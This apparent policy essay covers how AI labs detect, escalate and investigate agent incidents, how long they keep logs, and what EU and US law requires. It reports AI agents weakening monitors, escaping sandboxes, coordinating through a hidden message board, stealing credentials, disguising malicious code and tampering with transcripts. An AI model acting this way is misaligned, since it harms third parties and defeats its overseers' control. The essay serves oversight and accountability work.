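The severity a lab assigns to an alert determines how quickly anyone responds. OpenAI's highest level, P0, is the only one that pages its Security team immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company did not assign P0 to two recent cases in which agents had weakened monitoring. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI would now treat as P0. Agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open each other's files, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public website. According to the dates Mediafax gives for two other incidents, OpenAI discovered them 10 and 22 days after they happened.

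In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers for each level. The triggers may include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which occurred on the package server. If the criteria are vague, on-call staff will have to decide at night whether something is serious, which is what the levels are meant to prevent. If no alert reaches a level, the response for that level also goes untested. LLMBase reports that, in figures from March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding agents had sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers as moderately severe, and none at the highest level.

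Some findings come from people instead of monitors. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unexpected behaviour. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report such behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. With such a route, the team that saw agents using the message board in May might have told the leaders who still did not know about it in July. The route works only if researchers recognise that they have something to report.

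Slow changes need a different response from emergencies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff track the number of flags from step to step during training and use the trend to help decide whether to continue or modify a run.

### Anthropic's changes, and the results so far

Anthropic now has a classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. This happens without waiting for someone to judge the flag, but only for behaviour the classifier recognises. Anthropic also built a similar classifier for high-risk training environments, designed not to reward models for evading it. Some of those environments were to stay paused until a person had reviewed them.

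A person still has to decide about other flagged training environments. Anthropic announced tighter criteria for dismissing these flags but didn't say what the criteria were. Without a count of past mistakes, outsiders also have no baseline for judging whether the change works.

OpenAI has reported one live case, in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI responded much faster than it did in July, but this is a single case, and it happened in the part of the company's work with the strongest paging.

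OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this replay, and the October post gives no detection rates.

### One flag, from alert to closed entry

Suppose the lab in the earlier example now lets its agents download software from an internal package server. On Tuesday 17 March, it is running the weekly programming test in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. All the details below are invented.

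| Time | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:02 | A monitor flags a tool reply that contains a page from a public website | The software rates the flag as serious and pages the on-call reader |
| 14:09 | The reader opens the tool call and the reply, then the agent's explanation that the page was already stored in the container | She does not accept the explanation as grounds for dismissal and looks for the file |
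| 14:20 | She finds no such file and requests the server's network log, which will take an hour | The flag stays open |
| 14:32 | Thirty minutes have passed since the page | She pauses every run that uses the server and tells the head of evaluations |
| 15:25 | The network log shows that the server fetched the page from the internet at 13:58 | She marks the flag as real |
| 15:50 | A second reader, from another team, examines the evidence and finds two more runs that did the same | He agrees that the flag is real |
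| 16:30 | The head of evaluations reads both reports | She withdraws approval for the test, discards the day's scores and warns the owners of other tests that use the server |
| Wednesday 11:00 | An engineer blocks the route | He enters the change in the register |
| 13:00 | A connection test finds no way out, and a planted request raises a flag within two minutes | The head of evaluations approves a restart |
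| 13:20 | The log's owner writes down the cause, the runs affected, the lost scores and who made each decision | She closes the entry |

The reader paused the runs 53 minutes before she had proof. If she had waited for the network log, the other runs could have used the same route in the meantime. If she had found the file in the container and its text had matched the reply, she could have proposed dismissing the flag at 14:20, and the second reader would have checked.

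The pause lasted almost a day, mostly because of the repair and follow-up tests. A lab in a hurry will want to restart as soon as the engineer finishes the repair, but OpenAI's agents got out again soon after the company's fix in July.

### Who can stop a run or withdraw a deployment

In the example, everyone knew who could pause the runs and who could withdraw approval. In real labs this is often unclear, at least from outside. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI studied a generic AI developer based on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security reports that they found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit has finished, but no publicly named role that can withdraw the model.

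The analysis relies on public documents, so the companies may have given someone this power without announcing it. But a researcher who finds a problem at night needs to know whom to call, and an unwritten arrangement may fail when that person is away. In its August report, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides on pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their return, but does not name the roles. OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. A lab needs an equally clear procedure for moving a model back to an earlier stage.

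It makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few restart it, because a mistaken pause usually wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken restart can let an agent attack someone else's computers. Researchers may object that any nervous colleague could then ruin a week's training. The lab can limit this risk by letting a pause lapse after 24 hours if a named senior person has seen the evidence and hasn't extended it. Withdrawing an internal deployment is more disruptive because other staff may depend on the model, so that decision should fall to one named person (with a deputy) who doesn't answer to the team that wants to use the model.

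The authority to stop an AI system only helps if the order arrives in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines what can go wrong when safety staff order the shutdown of a coding agent. In some scenarios, no component breaks, but delays in the system keep the order from reaching the agent soon enough. OpenAI is building tools that would let responders stop all evaluations of a given type at once, which would remove one source of delay.

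### Testing the arrangement through internal audit

People who run a review procedure are badly placed to judge whether it works. Many companies give this job to an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers do the same. The auditors would check whether logs capture what matters, whether monitors produce alerts that staff can act on, and whether responders can contain an incident under real conditions.

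For log review, the auditors could run several tests:

- Compare the signed review records with the documentation console's own access log, to see whether readers opened the transcripts they claim to have read.
- Choose 20 dismissed flags at random and ask someone new to judge them.
- Send a planted alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response.
- Order the shutdown of a harmless run without warning and measure how long it takes.
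- Ask five people separately who can withdraw an internal deployment, and see whether they give the same name.

Reading the written procedure is not enough. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach but had left a known weakness unrepaired. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) gives a smaller example from a project where AI agents wrote the code. It reports that the human operator could check visible behaviour well, while the clearest failures were in things he could see only through software reports, such as backups, whether audits ran and whether monitoring was complete.

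Auditors employed by the lab know its systems and can read secret material safely, but outsiders may not trust a lab's review of itself. Internal auditors also lose their independence if they audit controls they recently helped to design. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews.

Companies in other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a lab might release three between audits. They suggest keeping the annual cycle for slow-changing matters such as who has authority, and auditing more often after an incident. More audits take up the time of the staff who should be reading logs, but some checks need almost no staff time. A program can list every overdue review and every flag that has stayed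 open too long, and send the list straight to the board.

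## Keeping records, opening them to outsiders, and what the law requires

Reviewers and auditors can examine only the records a lab still has. A retention period, the time a lab keeps a record before deleting it, has to cover the longest delay the lab expects between a problem and its discovery, plus a few days for staff to suspend deletion.

### Setting the period from the delay

Anthropic's review in July 2026 found hacking incidents from as far back as April, about three months earlier. Three months would have been too short a time to keep transcripts. If the company had deleted them after 90 days, all those from before 24 April would have been gone when the review began on 23 July.

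Delays in detecting other incidents in 2026 varied widely. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the main attack began on 8 July, 12 days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that a thief used METR's stolen access key for three weeks. METR overlooked the spending because its own experiments normally use so many tokens.

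| Case | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 12 days |
| Theft of METR's access key | About three weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest hacking incident found in July | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth hacking incident, from January | About seven months |
| Missing flags on Anthropic's contractor platforms | About eleven months |

Under a six-month retention period, the January transcript would have been deleted before staff found it in August. A one-year period would have been long enough for every case in the table, but only just for the last one.

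These delays may still be a poor guide, because a lab can measure them only for incidents it eventually finds. If it deletes transcripts after six months, it will probably never learn of an incident that would have taken seven months to find, so six months will seem long enough based on its own history.

A simple model shows how much a longer period helps. Suppose an undiscovered incident is equally likely to come to light in any month, and the mean delay is m months. If the lab keeps logs for T months, the share of incidents whose logs still exist at discovery is

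1 − e^(−T/m)

| Logs kept for | Mean delay of 3 months | Mean delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 39% |
| 6 months | 86% | 63% |
| 12 months | 98% | 86% |
| 24 months | Over 99% | 98% |

The approved version's logs are the baseline, so the lab has to keep them for longer than any delay in discovering a problem. Staff need them for as long as they use that version or anything developed from it.

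### Cost, personal data, secrets and lawsuits

Storing text is cheap. A transcript of five million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes, at four bytes per token. If all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review were that long, their transcripts would take up 2.8 terabytes and cost about $56 a month to store, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month. The roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search would cost about $190,000 a month at the same length, though most were probably far shorter. Copies of containers, recorded network traffic and model checkpoints take up much more space.

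Personal data is a stronger reason to delete logs. European data protection law requires organisations to keep such data no longer than they need it, and an agent's log can include data about people who have never dealt with the lab. The transcripts of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, for example, may contain stolen credentials and production data. If the lab deletes them, the victim may lose the best evidence of what happened. A lab can redact the sensitive values in the copy that reviewers use and store the original under separate access controls. Anthropic withheld most of its incident transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and promised to publish only one at first, lightly redacted.

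Logs also contain trade secrets, such as how a lab trains its models, and every copy held outside the lab increases the risk of theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had probed its public systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes that neither this incident nor the key theft exposed sensitive information. Letting outsiders read logs on the lab's premises is safer than letting them take copies away.

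According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Legal risk of this kind gives a lab a reason to keep fewer records, because a short retention period reduces what a court can later demand. But in the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant records, so staff need a way to switch off automatic deletion immediately.

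### Keeping some records longer than others

A lab can balance these pressures by giving different kinds of record different periods. The periods below are only illustrative.

| Record | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Change register, approvals, run settings and a hash of every transcript | The life of the system and anything developed from it, plus five years |
| Transcripts of agents that could run commands | Two years |
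| Other transcripts | One year, then a random 1% for longer |
| Container copies, caches and recorded network traffic | 90 days |
| Anything linked to an open flag, incident or legal demand | Until a named person closes the matter |

The second row depends on what the agent could do, because the description of its environment may be wrong. Anthropic's staff believed the environments in its hacking incidents were sealed, so a rule that kept transcripts longer only for agents recorded as having internet access would have given those incidents the shorter retention period.

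The lab has to choose these groups before anyone knows which records will matter. In July, OpenAI's agents kept their main message board in a package server's cache, which holds temporary copies that engineers routinely clear. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so a 90-day retention period would have been long enough, but a nightly clean-up could have destroyed the most important evidence.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

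Even well-kept records may be too large or obscure for an outsider to use. The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best test of this so far. Three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate came to about $400,000 in credits.

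OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. The board's part of the cache held about 20 million files and folders. Agents began their messages with "zz", probably to put them first in the listing, and about 1.2 million entries began that way. Most of these entries were fragments of larger files, which the investigators reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files.

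The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they thought the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the board's activity. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

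The investigators learned much more by returning to the site. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and for the first two visits it supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, selected by a broader search for agents that had used the board. They learned only on this third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that assigned work to many others.

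Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read them all unaided. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $300 per transcript if we attribute all the spending to the transcripts.

### What the investigators could not establish

Sol had itself taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Greenblatt and his colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no specific lie. They found it too willing to accept an agent's view of its own actions. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because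 other agents had approved it.

Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a lot of data out of an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check. Using another developer's model would at least have avoided asking a participant to judge the incident, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its secret logs.

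OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, none of which covered OpenAI's response, its safeguards, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed at most 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

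The investigators' own caution was a less visible limit. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

The investigation shows that outsiders can learn a great deal from a lab's logs in a few days if the lab helps them. Most of the findings concern what agents did and wrote, which the investigators could at least spot-check. The investigators can say much less about whether OpenAI handled the incident well. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but such advisers work for the company.

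### Hugging Face's reconstruction of the same attack

Hugging Face had to investigate as the victim, without the attacking agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. In hours rather than the usual days, they rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a later account that covers about 17,600 recovered actions.

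Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. METR's team ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which gave the team a version of Sol without them. A lab should therefore choose and test a model for analysing its logs before it has an incident to investigate.

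Hugging Face could repair its systems using the records of the attackers' actions, but it could not identify the attacker from them. On 16 July the company still did not know which model was involved. It later inferred that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to their tests. Greenblatt and his colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scoring program worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Their explanation has better evidence, although it relies partly on Sol's reading of the transcripts.

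### The EU's AI Act

As of December 2026, the clearest legal duty to keep AI logs is in the European Union's AI Act, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026) explains that Article 12 requires these systems to automatically record risks and modifications, data for monitoring them after release, and data about their operation, throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system.

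In amendments of July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a company may need a change register to show whether the Act applies. Ben, on the blog of the software vendor Grepture, advises companies to start logging before the deadline. Vendors have an interest in giving this advice, but it is correct, because a company can't recreate old logs when a regulator asks for them.

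Most research falls outside the Act. In the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the market, or that put AI systems into service. It exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit seems aimed at planned trials, so an evaluation that reaches the internet by accident probably remains exempt.

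A system used only inside a company is not automatically exempt, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use. If a lab used an AI system to screen its job applicants, it would have to keep logs starting in December 2027. An agent that writes the lab's research code is not on the high-risk list.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic develop. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply:

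- Companies that sign it keep documents on a model's design, evaluations and safeguards for ten years after it reaches the market.
- They send a first report within two to 15 days of learning of an incident, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the limit is five days.
- They keep their incident documents for at least five years.

None of this requires them to keep every transcript. The code covers incidents throughout a model's life, including development, but The Next Web argues that the duties apply only once a model is on the market. The internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. About 5% of the agents ran on Sol, which OpenAI had released, so the company might still have had a duty to report those agents' part in the attack.

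The July amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. The Office can order the company to provide access to a system and retain data, and it can appoint independent auditors. It can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act, so they give it no general right to inspect exempt research.

### State laws in the United States

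California's law covers internal models more directly. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has additional rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months.

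Developers covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). Another covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might fall into this last category because agents tampered with their transcripts, but they were trying to fool a scoring program, and it is debatable whether that counts.

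SB 53 does not require developers to keep logs of their models' behaviour. If a company removes secrets from a document it has to publish, it must keep the full version for five years, but this rule does not cover the records behind the document. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so good records could help a company defend a statement that turns out to be wrong.

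New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that these reports must state whether internal use was involved, so the law clearly reaches some internal models. Like SB 53, it requires reports but not logs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can make further rules. A lab's lawyers also need to check Illinois' SB 315.

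On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor would need records, but the reported terms do not require the companies to keep logs.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover a model used only inside a lab? | Does it require logs? |
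|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes for a high-risk use, but not for exempt research | Yes, for at least six months |
| AI Act, general-purpose models, with the code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Generally not, if the model never reaches the market | No, but it requires documents and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | No, only reports |
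| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes | No, only reports |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Possibly, through company-wide controls | Not in its reported terms |

### Should the law require logs of internal research?

The case for a legal duty rests mainly on harm to people outside the lab. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. If a victim doesn't notice an attack, the lab's logs may be the only usable evidence, and the victim has no say in whether the lab keeps them.

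A duty to report also works poorly without a duty to keep records. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a lab that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. A lab that deletes its logs after a month may find little even if it looks. These rules disadvantage companies that search their old transcripts, as Anthropic did, compared with those that don't.

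Outsiders currently depend on the company's goodwill. Platformer notes that OpenAI published more detail than it had to and gave outside researchers access voluntarily. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this for serious incidents if companies do not volunteer it.

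Opponents can point to the cost of logging, though storage is probably a small part of it. Securing the logs, removing personal data and answering regulators' requests would take far more staff time. This work would burden small labs and universities most, but a threshold like California's would exempt them.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, especially to publication. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. This would let anyone check a company's account. But the records can include stolen passwords, working attack methods and details of a victim's systems. Hugging Face itself valued keeping its attack logs in-house. Requiring companies to preserve the logs and show them to an authorised investigator would avoid most of this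 danger, if the investigator can keep them safe.

A legal duty might also give people more reason to leave their suspicions out of the record. Staff might discuss doubts by phone, or a lab might define a "run" narrowly so that fewer count. No one has measured how large this effect would be. It would probably be much larger for the reasons and concerns that people enter by hand than for the tool calls that software records automatically.

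Aviation offers a partial remedy. Airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, but US law restricts the release of the recordings and bars the use of the safety board's reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI law could likewise require automatic logs while limiting the use of staff notes against the people who wrote them. The protection would have to exclude deliberate concealment, or a company could use it to escape responsibility.

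Any such law would also have to allow for changes in what the logs reveal. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and a review of research. It concludes that current ways of auditing and investigating AI systems are likely to become less effective unless developers act to preserve them. If models stop writing their reasoning in readable form, a rule requiring labs to keep that reasoning will preserve little of use. A duty to record agents' actions, tools and permissions should remain useful for longer.

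The best-supported rule would cover agents that can run commands or reach other computers, and would exempt text-only experiments. It would require labs to keep the agents' logs for at least a year and would allow outside investigators to read them after a serious incident. This rule would have covered the 2026 hacking incidents at both companies, even though staff believed the tests were isolated, because it depends on what the agents could do, regardless of whether anyone planned to release the model.
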